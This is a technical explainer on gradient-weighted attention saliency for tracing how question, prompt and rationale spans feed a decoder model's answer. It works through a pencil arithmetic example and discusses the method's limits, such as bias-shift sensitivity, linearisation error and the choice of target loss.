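# Layer-wise saliency analysis of information flow between question, prompt and rationale in decoder-only language models

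## The question, the prompt, the rationale and the attention that connects them

Layer-wise saliency analysis estimates how strongly one part of a text influences a language model's processing of a later part, and at what depth in the model this happens. Researchers have applied it to reasoning by comparing three parts of a text: the problem posed (the question), the instruction that triggers reasoning (the prompt), and the reasoning the model writes before it answers (the rationale). The method combines the model's attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one, with gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the model's output. This requires access to the model's internals, so the method works only on models whose parameters a researcher can load and run.

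### One problem with its spans marked

The best-known triggering instruction is "Let's think step by step." In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model "Q:" and a question, then "A:" and this instruction, and let it continue the text. They called this zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. A chain of thought is reasoning in written steps, and "zero-shot" means that the input contains no worked examples. They then fed the whole text back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" at the end, to get an answer that a program could mark.

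The gains in maths were large for the time. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. These figures are now dated because many later models write out their reasoning without any such instruction. The format still suits analysis because the parts of the text have clear boundaries.

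One invented problem will serve throughout:

| Span | Text | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Mia has 3 boxes of 4 pencils. She gives away 5 pencils. How many are left? | 1–19 |
| Prompt | Let's think step by step. | 20–25 |
| Rationale | 3 boxes of 4 pencils make 12 pencils. 12 minus 5 is 7. | 26–40 |
| Answer | The answer is 7. | 41–45 |

A token is the unit of text a model handles, usually a word or a piece of one. The count above treats each word, number and punctuation mark as one token and leaves out "Q:" and "A:", which aren't part of any span. A real tokenizer would split some of this text differently ("Let's" often becomes two tokens). "Prompt" here means only the instruction, although in most writing on language models, including Kojima and colleagues', it means the whole input.

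The answer step is where the model states its final answer, here the "7" at position 44. Finding it takes some care because another "7" appears at position 39, inside the rationale, and a model may keep writing after it has answered. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024) brought saliency analysis to these three spans in *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They found that the final answer does not always come in the last step, and used text-matching patterns to locate it.

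### Layers and the running vector

The models studied here are decoder-only transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder. Such a model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The decoding program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

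Inside the model, each position starts with a vector, a list of numbers, often several thousand, that represents its token. Each layer in a stack then adds something to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers below. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the token at the next position. The "7" at position 44 therefore comes from the vector at position 43, the position of the word "is".

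Layers near the input are called shallow, and layers near the output are called deep. The boundary between them is a convention. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts the second half of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, layers 25 to 48, as deep.

A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. In slightly simplified notation from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one head computes, at position $i$,

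$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O .$$

The query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ are shorter vectors that the head computes from the residual stream with learned matrices, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $a_{i,j}$ that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by the matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$.

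The model has to produce "12" from position 31, the word "make". Suppose that a head there gives a weight of 0.4 to the "3" at position 3, another 0.4 to the "4" at position 6, and spreads the rest over other positions. The vector at "make" then receives a mixture dominated by the value vectors of those two numbers. Position 31 is the query position, which reads from the key positions, 3 and 6, so information moves from key to query. The weights determine only which positions a head reads from. Separate matrices, which produce the values and the output, determine what information it moves, a division that Elhage and colleagues stress.

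### The attention matrix and the causal mask

The attention weights of one head in one layer form a square table called the attention matrix. For the pencil problem, it has 45 rows and 45 columns. Rows stand for query positions and columns for key positions, a convention also followed in work such as *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026). Each row adds up to 1. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads would produce 1,600 such matrices for this text.

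Nearly half of each matrix is zero because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the raw score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a lower triangular matrix, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, 1,035 of the 2,025 cells can hold a nonzero weight.

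The spans divide this triangle into blocks. Question-to-prompt flow occupies rows 20 to 25 of columns 1 to 19 (114 cells), question-to-rationale flow occupies rows 26 to 40 of the same columns (285 cells), and prompt-to-rationale flow occupies rows 26 to 40 of columns 20 to 25 (90 cells). The rows belong to the receiving span, which is easy to get backwards because each flow's name puts the sending span first.

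The mask also makes the order of the text matter. In Kojima and colleagues' format, the prompt follows the question, so its tokens can attend to the question. If the same instruction comes before the question, the question-to-prompt block is zero in every head of every layer, however well the model reasons.

### Why attention is where to look

The feed-forward block, the other half of a layer, transforms the vector at one position and adds the result back at the same position. Vaswani and colleagues apply it "to each position separately and identically". Normalization, which rescales the vectors between blocks, also works position by position. Attention is therefore the only operation in a standard decoder that moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current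 one. At "make", such a model would have no access to the 3 or the 4.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, a tool for tracing which inputs a model's output depends on, turn this into a theorem. Take a small change in the (normalized) vector at an earlier position $s$ and ask how it alters the output $o_t$ of one head at a later position $t$. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial \hat h_s} = a_{t,s}\, W_O W_V \;+\; \frac{a_{t,s}}{\sqrt d}\, W_O\,(v_s - \bar o_t)\,(W_K^{\top} q_t)^{\top}.$$

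The first term is the route through the value, where the content at $s$ changes and the head passes the change on. The second is the route through the key, where a change at $s$ alters how much weight $s$ attracts. This matters to the extent that the value $v_s$ differs from $\bar o_t$, the average the head was already collecting. Both terms carry the factor $a_{t,s}$, so no first-order change gets through when that weight is zero. By chaining this result over layers, Xu and colleagues show that a span has no first-order effect on a position if no path of nonzero attention weights connects the two.

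The theorem has exceptions and limits. Some hybrid models replace part of their attention layers with state-space layers, which pass a running summary along the text, so a map of attention shows only some of the information flow. Other models use sliding windows, which set the weights beyond a certain distance to zero. The theorem establishes where information can travel, but in an ordinary layer every permitted weight is at least slightly positive, so it rules out very little in practice. Xu and colleagues also prove that a head can give a span heavy weight without using it, which is a good reason not to treat the attention matrix by itself as a map of influence.

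Depth also limits what information a head can use. A head in layer 3 reads the other positions as layer 2 left them, not as deeper layers will later change them, a restriction that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls counterintuitive. If the "step" at position 24 receives information about pencils in layer 3, a rationale position can read it from there in layer 4 at the earliest. Information that travels from the question through the prompt to the rationale must therefore reach the prompt at least one layer before it reaches the rationale.

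During generation, information also moves between positions outside attention, because the token the model outputs at one position becomes the input at the next. If the model outputs "12" at position 31, the output of the deep layers there reaches the first layer at position 32 only as that token.

### Loss and gradient

Weighing attention by its effect requires a number that measures the output, usually the cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes. For one chosen token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives the "7" at position 44 a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The target loss is the loss whose gradient the researcher takes.

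A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as some number inside the model changes. Suppose the gradient for one attention weight is −0.5. Raising that weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.005 and make the "7" a little more probable. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every attention weight in every head and layer. The saliency score of a weight is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, so a connection scores high only if it is in use and the output is sensitive to it.

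### What the analysis asks

Once every cell has a score, the researcher averages the scores over each block of the matrix and over the heads of a layer. The average for a pair of spans is a span flow, and plotting it against layer number gives a layer curve. The curves show which spans feed which, and at what depth in the model. Yuan and colleagues were drawn to the method because they wanted to know whether the flows differ between runs that succeed and runs that fail. They had a GSM8K problem that a model solved under the prompt "Don't think. Just feel." but got wrong under "Let's think step by step." An instruction that is better on average can be worse for a given question.

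The labels "good reasoning" and "bad reasoning" refer only to whether the answer is correct. If the model had written "3 boxes and 4 pencils make 7 pencils. 7 minus 5 is 2." and answered 2, the run would count as bad. If it had stopped after the first sentence and answered 7, the run would count as good, although the reasoning is nonsense and the number is right by luck. Comparing the groups therefore compares right answers with wrong ones, and a claim about the quality of the steps needs further evidence.

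### Where the method comes from

Gradient saliency was first applied to images. Simonyan and colleagues (2014), summarized in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), took the gradient of a classifier's score with respect to every pixel and displayed it as a picture, bright where a small change would most alter the prediction. Researchers later used gradients to score attention weights too. When Wang and colleagues did so in 2023, they called it common practice and cited Michel and colleagues (2019). They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its input, and measured the flow into and out of the examples' label words, such as "Positive" and "Negative". Yuan and colleagues (2024) kept the score but applied it to the question, prompt and rationale, and reported stronger flows in good runs than in bad ones. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow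 Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that produce long reasoning unasked. It has no separate span for a triggering prompt and divides the text into question, thinking and summary. It also cuts the thinking into steps, because maps of single tokens become unreadable at that length. Xiaosong Yuan and Xiaofeng Zhang worked on both the 2024 and the 2026 study, so the second is not an independent check of the first. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, applies the 2023 method nearly unchanged to the flow from a question to the answer option that the model selects.

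## Scoring one attention weight

Let $a_j$ be the weight that a head gives to key position $j$ from some fixed query position, $L$ the target loss, and $g_j = \partial L/\partial a_j$ its gradient for that weight. The saliency score that Yuan and colleagues use is then

$$s_j = |a_j\, g_j| .$$

The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero.

### Deletion as a straight-line estimate

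Setting $a_j$ to zero is a step of $-a_j$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, gives the resulting change in the loss as

$$L(a_j \to 0) - L \;=\; -a_j g_j \;+\; \tfrac12\, a_j^2\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_j^2} \;-\; \cdots$$

The first term is the change in loss that would result if the loss kept changing at its current rate as the weight fell to zero. The score is the size of this term. The calculation holds every other weight in the layer fixed, including those in the same row, but lets deeper layers respond to the head's new output.

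In the last step of the pencil problem, the model has to produce "7" after the word "is" at position 43. Suppose one head at that position divides its attention among three rationale tokens: the full stop at position 40, the "7" at 39 and the "12" at 35.

| Key token | Weight | Gradient | Estimated change in loss if deleted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.012 | 0.012 |
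| "7" | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| "12" | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The head puts most of its attention on the full stop, but this token has the lowest score because the loss hardly depends on the information the head takes from it. Attention to the "7" makes the right answer more probable, and attention to the "12" makes it less probable. The "12" gets a sixth of the full stop's attention, but its score is about eight times as high.

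The gradient $g_j$ depends on what the head would copy from position $j$. Let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that the head adds at the query position. Then $g_j = (v_j W_O)\cdot u$, where $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$ and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. A token gets a large gradient if its transformed value vector $v_j W_O$ lies along a direction that raises or lowers the loss.

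The estimate is popular because it takes little computation. A researcher who actually deleted the weights one at a time would have to run the model once for each. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads has 1,656,000 nonzero attention weights on the 45 tokens of the pencil problem. The estimate scores all of them with one forward and one backward pass.

### The same estimate for heads and patches

Researchers used the product to score whole heads before anyone applied it to these three spans. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave each head's output a multiplier, normally 1, and defined the head's importance as the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that multiplier. By the chain rule, this gradient equals the head's output times the gradient with respect to that output, so it is the saliency product for a whole head instead of a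 single weight. They noted that it matches a Taylor method from earlier work on pruning, the removal of parts a network can do without. Removing heads in order of increasing importance, they could cut about 20% of the heads in a translation model and about 40% in the text encoder BERT with no noticeable harm. This order also worked better than ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone. These results are good evidence for the estimate when it ranks heads over many texts, but it is noisier for a single weight in a single text.

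Another related method builds on activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal value with the value it takes on an altered input (such as the pencil problem with other numbers) and measures the change in the output. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating that change as the difference between the two values times the gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this estimate to find the subnetwork responsible for a task. Their method did better than the existing automated methods and needed only two forward passes and one backward pass.

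The saliency score is the special case in which the internal value is one attention weight and the replacement is zero. Zero is an odd replacement because a softmax never gives exactly zero to a position that the causal mask permits, whereas a patched value is one that the model produces on some input.

### Rows that sum to one

Deleting the full stop leaves a row that sums to 0.4, which a softmax never produces. Serrano and Smith (2019) faced this problem in *Is Attention Interpretable?* when they zeroed attention weights in text classifiers. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, because otherwise the attention layer's output would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

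The first-order effect of this kind of deletion is easy to derive. Rescaling turns every other weight $a_k$ into $a_k/(1-a_j)$, an increase of $a_k a_j/(1-a_j)$. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding up gives

$$\Delta_j \;=\; -a_j g_j + \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\sum_{k\neq j} a_k g_k \;=\; \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,\bigl(\bar g - g_j\bigr), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k a_k g_k .$$

Here $\bar g$ is the attention-weighted mean of the gradients in the row. A token now matters to the extent that its gradient differs from this mean.

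In the example, the mean is 0.012 − 0.15 + 0.10 = −0.038. The effects of deletion become −0.087 for the full stop, +0.198 for the "7" and −0.115 for the "12". The tokens stay in the same order by size, but the full stop's effect is now about seven times as large as its score. When the full stop is deleted, rescaling moves 0.45 of its 0.6 weight to the "7" and 0.15 to the "12". The first transfer lowers the estimated loss by 0.225, and the second raises it by 0.15. Together, these transfers account for nearly all of the full stop's effect.

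The renormalised effect can be computed from the gradient with respect to the raw score, the number that goes into the softmax. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) derives this gradient, which is $a_j(g_j - \bar g)$ in the present notation. The renormalised effect is minus this, divided by $1-a_j$, so a researcher who already has the weights and their gradients can compute it without another run.

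The renormalised effect has a weakness of its own, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. In their toy case, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. If either of the first two tokens is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output doesn't change. The renormalised effect is therefore zero for both tokens, although removing both at once would change the output completely. The plain score, $|a_j g_j|$, is nonzero for both. Such redundancy seems to be common. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset, though the exact counts also depend on the cut-offs they chose. The two occurrences of "12" in the pencil rationale are an obvious candidate.

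Renormalised deletion better describes removing one token from a row, but the plain score can be a better guide to a group of tokens that can substitute for one another. According to Edin and colleagues, the choice depends on whether the change being considered would affect several weights together.

Serrano and Smith's experiments give the plain product some support, even under renormalised deletion. They removed items in order of attention weight, gradient, or the product of the two until the classifier changed its decision. Removing items by the product often took far fewer removals than using attention alone, but usually only slightly fewer than using the gradient. Most of the useful information was therefore in the gradient. Their models were small classifiers with one or two attention layers, so the result may not carry over to a deep decoder.

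### Adding a constant to every value

A more awkward problem appears when one rewrites the model without changing what it computes. Add the same vector $c$ to every value vector of a head. Because the weights in a row sum to one, the head's output changes by exactly $cW_O$, whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_j a_j (v_j + c)\,W_O \;=\; \sum_j a_j v_j W_O \;+\; c\,W_O .$$

We now subtract $cW_O$ from the layer's output bias, a constant vector that the layer adds at every position. The two changes cancel, so for every input the new model has the same attention weights, residual stream after the layer and output probabilities as the old one.

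Each gradient $g_j$ changes from $(v_jW_O)\cdot u$ to $(v_jW_O)\cdot u + (cW_O)\cdot u$. The extra term is the same for every key position in the row. If it equals 0.5 in the example row, the gradients become 0.52, 0 and 1.5.

| Key token | Score | Score after the shift | Renormalised effect, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.012 | 0.312 | −0.087 |
| "7" | 0.15 | 0 | +0.198 |
| "12" | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.115 |

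The full stop moves from last to first, and the "7", whose deletion mattered most, now has a score of zero. The renormalised effect is unchanged because the shift adds 0.5 to both $g_j$ and the mean gradient $\bar g$, so $\bar g - g_j$ stays the same. As the shift becomes very large, every score approaches the attention weight times the same constant, so the saliency map approaches a scaled map of raw attention.

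Exact deletion has the same defect as its linear estimate. Setting $a_j$ to zero removes $v_jW_O$ in the first version of the model and $(v_j+c)W_O$ in the second. The effect of zeroing one weight while holding everything else fixed therefore depends not only on what the model computes but also on how its parameters split that computation between values and biases.

Software such as TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, routinely makes this kind of change. Its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module includes a step that moves value biases into output biases. On a model with value biases, the same saliency code can give different scores before and after this step.

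Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues made a closely related argument about ordinary inputs in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They showed that many saliency methods give misleading attributions when a constant shift is added to the input data, even though the shift does not affect the model's behaviour. They proposed that a saliency method should be as insensitive to such a transformation as the model is. The score $|a_jg_j|$ fails the corresponding requirement for attention.

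How much this matters depends on the comparison. If a researcher compares good and bad runs of one model in one parametrization, the arbitrary part is the same kind of quantity in both groups, but its size can differ because $u$ varies from run to run and from row to row. A gap between the groups could therefore grow or shrink under a change that leaves the model's behaviour alone. Subtracting the row's mean from each gradient before multiplying fixes this with little extra computation. It gives $|a_j(g_j-\bar g)|$, the size of the raw-score gradient, which the shift doesn't change. For the example row, the corrected scores are 0.035, 0.139 and 0.104. If a map looks much the same with and without the subtraction, its shape doesn't come from the arbitrary constant.

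### Steps too long for a straight line

Both formulas so far are first-order estimates, so they can be inaccurate for a change as large as moving a weight from 0.6 to 0. Suppose the answer is either "7" or one other token, and the log-odds of "7" are ten times the weight on some helpful token. With a weight of 0.6, the log-odds are 6, the probability of "7" is 0.9975 and the loss is 0.0025. The loss is nearly flat at this point, so the gradient is only −0.025 and the score is 0.015. Deleting the weight would bring the log-odds to zero and the loss to 0.69, an increase more than 40 times as large as the score.

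A softmax inside the model can flatten a gradient in the same way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys for this reason. If a head gives 0.99 of its attention to one token, a slight change in the query hardly moves that weight, although a larger change may move it nearly to 0. Their corrected method, AtP\*, computes the new attention row exactly and multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient for that weight. Renormalised deletion is the same calculation with a different new row. For example, if a row has two tokens with weights 0.99 and 0.01 and gradients that differ by 1, the raw-score gradient for the first token has a size of 0.0099. Renormalised deletion undoes the flattening by dividing this by $1-a_j$, which is 0.01 here, so the effect has a size of 0.99.

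The saliency score avoids that problem because it uses gradients taken after the head's own softmax, but the feed-forward blocks, the softmaxes of deeper layers and the output still lie between the weight and the loss.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large such errors get for whole heads and neurons. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the linear estimate's average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one case, a GPT-2 head that ranked 7th by its true effect ranked 27th by the estimate, which was too low by a factor of 4.4. They traced most of the error to the network downstream of the component, and the component's own curvature was almost no help in predicting it. No such figures exist here for single attention weights, but a weight feeds into the same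 downstream network.

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second term of the Taylor expansion. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, this cut the error from 20% to 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and splitting the step into five parts cut it to 4%. But for the smaller Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the step was too long for even a second-order approximation. In the confident model example, the second-order estimate is 0.059, which is four times the score but still far from 0.69.

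Integrated gradients deal with curvature by measuring the gradient at many points along the way. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied the idea to attention weights in BERT. They multiply all the attention weights $A$ of a layer by a factor $\alpha$, let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1, and average the gradient over this path:

$$\text{Attr}_j \;=\; a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha ,$$

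where $F$ is the model's output for the class in question. In place of the integral, they add up the gradients at 20 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and divide by 20. The plain score, apart from its absolute value, corresponds to using only the last of these points, $\alpha = 1$. In the confident example, where only one weight varies, the 20 points give 0.62 against the true 0.69, because the path passes through small weights, where the loss is still steep. With an exact integral, the attributions of a whole layer add up to the difference between the output with the layer's attention and the output without it, a property known as completeness.

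On BERT, the method gave little credit to a separator token that attracted a lot of attention. For a pair of sentences that the model classed as contradictory, it gave most credit to the connections between "don't" in one and "I know" in the other. For choosing which heads to prune, the method was competitive with the measure from Michel and colleagues and sometimes better. With a tenth of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was about 60% using this method and about 40% using Michel and colleagues' measure.

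With twenty points in each of 40 layers, this method needs 800 forward and backward passes, while the plain score needs one. Running it separately for each head takes even longer. Zhang and Wang put the time at about 25 GPU-days per task with ten points on models of 8 billion parameters or more. Most groups can check a few runs this way, but using it for every run in a large comparison often isn't feasible.

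More computation does not solve the two earlier problems. Before the end of the path, each row sums to less than 1 (0.5 at the halfway point), which the model's softmax could not produce. The value shift also changes the result, because at $\alpha = 0$ the original head adds nothing, while the shifted head no longer adds the constant $cW_O$ that the bias still subtracts. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises a related objection, that zero attention is hard to treat as a neutral starting point when other heads and the residual stream remain active.

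### What the absolute value discards

Taking the absolute value removes the product's sign, which shows the direction of the effect. In the example row, deleting the "7" raises the loss and deleting the "12" lowers it, so the head's attention to the "7" helps the right answer and its attention to the "12" hurts it. Their scores, 0.15 and 0.10, differ only in size. A strong flow from the prompt to the rationale can therefore mean that the instruction is helping the model reach the right answer or that it is misleading the model.

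Harmful contributions are not rare. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and removing four of those improved the translations. Michel and colleagues still found it crucial to take the absolute value, because their measure averages over many texts and a head that helps a lot on one text and hurts a lot on another would otherwise seem unimportant. Positive and negative values can cancel in the same way when averaged over thousands of cells. Hao and colleagues keep the sign because they want to know which connections support a particular prediction. The obvious compromise for span flows is to average positive and negative products separately, which requires no extra runs.

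Taking the absolute value does not prevent all cancellation, because a weight can affect the output both directly through the residual stream and indirectly through deeper layers, and the gradient has already summed these effects. If one route raises the loss and another lowers it by nearly as much, the sum is close to zero, and a small error in either part can make the estimate far smaller than the true effect. Kramár and colleagues found important components that attribution patching had missed for this reason. AtP\* counters the problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

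## Choosing the target loss and running the model

Every saliency score is computed from a loss. When the model's output ends in "The answer is 7.", that loss can be taken on the "7" alone, summed over everything the model wrote, or taken on each token separately. The choice determines which rows of an attention matrix can receive a score and how much the scores depend on the model's confidence as well as its attention.

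### From the question to the matrices

The model first writes its rationale and answer. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a given question and prompt always produced the same text. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu and colleagues instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so the same input can lead to both correct and incorrect runs. With either method, it is best to save the token IDs along with the text, because a tokenizer may split the saved text differently.

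The next step is to find the answer in the output. Yuan and colleagues wrote three text patterns, variants of "the answer is" followed by a number, a letter, or yes or no. When the output matched one of them, their program stopped the generation and computed the scores. Such patterns can easily fail. They find no match in "So Mia has 7 left." and match too early in "The answer is 12 minus 5, which is 7." The patterns also have a place for a comma or full stop after the answer. If this punctuation is required, the program won't stop at the "1" when a tokenizer splits "12" into two digits. It will also stop one token after the answer in the pencil problem, at position 45.

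Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not locate some irregular answers precisely and that this may affect their analysis. They also used the scores to choose prompts, but this brought little gain on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, and they suggested irregular output formats as a possible reason. Missed answers can also bias a comparison. A rationale that strays from the problem is probably less likely to end with a standard answer phrase, so the bad group may contain only the more orderly failures. Reporting the share of missed runs in each group would show how serious this bias is.

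Kojima and colleagues' closing phrase makes the search unnecessary because the answer comes right after it, but the phrase adds text that the model did not generate. The output of some newer models already marks the boundary between reasoning and answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these two open-weight reasoning models write their reasoning in an "analysis" channel and their answer in a "final" channel, with special tokens between messages. The answer message may still be several sentences long.

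The researcher then runs the model a second time, feeding in the saved text in one forward pass to get whole attention matrices. During generation, a program normally processes one new position at a time and reuses the stored keys and values of earlier positions, so at the answer step each head computes only a single row of its matrix. The causal mask gives each position access to the same tokens in both runs, so the attention weights are the same apart from rounding. A backward pass from the target loss then gives the gradients. PyTorch, the library most researchers use, discards the gradients of intermediate values such as attention weights unless the program requests them before the backward pass.

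Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. A program that takes the loss at position 44 instead of 43 measures how the model predicts the full stop, not the "7". The formula printed by Xu and colleagues has a similar problem, because it pairs the loss on token $t$ with row $t$ of the attention matrix, but the model predicts token $t$ before it processes position $t$. Taken literally, the formula would make every score zero, so they presumably mean row $t-1$.

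### One token, all tokens, or each row's own token

Yuan and colleagues call the loss in their formula "the cross-entropy" and do not specify which tokens it covers. They discuss which output token to examine and compute the scores at the answer step, so they most likely used the loss on the answer token alone. A loss over the whole text would also fit the formula, and they had not released their code when the paper appeared. The two losses differ enough to change what their maps mean.

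| Target | Backward passes | Prompt rows that can score in the last layer | Rationale rows that can score in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer token, "7" | 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| Sum over tokens 26–45 | 1 | 1 of 6 | 15 of 15 |
| Each row's own next token | 44 | 6 of 6 | 15 of 15 |

The loss on the answer token is the natural choice for measuring what the final answer depends on, but it gives little weight to the computation that produced the rationale. Suppose a head at "make" (position 31) attends to the "3" and the "4", and this leads the model to write "12". In the second run, "12" is part of the input and stays the same whatever that head does. The head's attention can then affect the loss only through other information that later positions read from the vector at position 31, so a connection that was essential to the reasoning can score close to zero.

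Summing the loss over all the generated tokens does give this head credit for "12", but the sum also includes every choice of wording. The model might give the first word of the rationale a probability of only 0.3, because "Mia" or "First" would have done as well, and then give "12" a probability of 0.98. The first word contributes a far stronger signal, although it has little to do with the arithmetic. Effects on different tokens can also cancel before the program takes the absolute value. If the program uses the mean loss instead of the sum, as training code usually does, a rationale's length alone lowers its scores.

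For each position, Xu and colleagues backpropagate from the loss on one token and keep only the corresponding row of attention weights. They stack these rows into a full matrix, in which each row shows what the model used to write the next token. This method suits the study of how each step in long reasoning draws on earlier ones, but it does not suit the study of question-to-prompt flow. In the pencil problem, rows 20 to 24 would show how the question helps the model predict "think", "step" and the rest of a fixed instruction, not how the model solves the problem. Only row 25, which predicts the first token of the rationale, is relevant to the solution.

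### Why question-to-prompt flow ends at zero

When the loss is computed on the "7", the only last-layer output that affects it is the vector at position 43. Attention in row 22 of that layer changes only the vector at position 22, which no later layer uses. The gradient for every weight in row 22 is therefore exactly zero, as it is for every other row except row 43. This holds for any standard decoder and any text, so question-to-prompt flow must be zero in the last layer, even if the prompt's tokens attend only to the question there.

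A model with two layers and three tokens shows how this affects a saliency map. The question token starts with the number 1, representing the information needed, and the prompt token and the answer position both start with 0. Each layer has one head, which adds an attention-weighted average of the numbers to each position's current number, and there are no feed-forward blocks. In both layers, the question can attend only to itself. The prompt gives a weight of 0.8 to the question and 0.2 to itself, and the answer position gives 0.1 to the question, 0.5 to the prompt and 0.4 to itself.

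After the first layer, the three positions hold 2, 0.8 and 0.1. The second layer raises the number at the answer position to

$$0.1 + 0.1\times 2 + 0.5\times 0.8 + 0.4\times 0.1 = 0.74 .$$

If this number is the log-odds of the right answer, its probability is 0.677, and the scores are as follows.

| Connection | Weight in both layers | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to prompt | 0.8 | 0.129 | 0 |
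| Prompt to answer position | 0.5 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Question to answer position | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.065 |

The two layers have identical attention, but the map shows the prompt gathering information in the first layer and passing it on in the second. The prompt takes in twice as much from the question in the second layer (1.6 against 0.8), but the question-to-prompt score there is zero because the answer no longer depends on what the prompt takes in. The map correctly shows that information travelled from the question to the prompt and then to the answer. In any decoder, the first step of such a route has to come in a lower layer than the second, so finding this order in a trained model is no evidence of what the model learned.

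The effect also extends below the last layer. In the second-to-last layer, the prompt's rows can affect the answer only if a head at position 43 attends to the prompt in the last layer. One layer lower, the information can also pass through a rationale token. Lower layers have more of these routes, so question-to-prompt flow tends to shrink as the layers go up, well before it reaches zero.

This bears on Wang and colleagues' claim that shallow layers aggregate information and deep layers extract it. They took the loss at the final position and compared the flow from the example texts into the label words with the flow from the label words to the final position. The flow into the label words dominated in shallow layers, and the flow to the final position dominated in deep ones. In the last layer, this result was inevitable because only the row of the final position could have nonzero saliency.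 Their baseline, the average flow between all other pairs of words, is therefore computed almost entirely from zeros in that layer.

They had other evidence, some of which avoids the problem. Cutting the label words off from the preceding text in the first five layers changed predictions considerably, which the architecture does not guarantee. Cutting them off in the last five layers had little effect, but in the last layer it could not have had any. To study extraction, they tested how well the final position's attention to each label word predicted the label that the model chose. The score reached nearly 0.8 in deep layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the shallow layers contributed very little. This test uses no gradient, and the final position's attention can affect the answer in every layer, so the rise with depth is real evidence of late extraction. The evidence for a contrast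 between shallow and deep aggregation is weaker.

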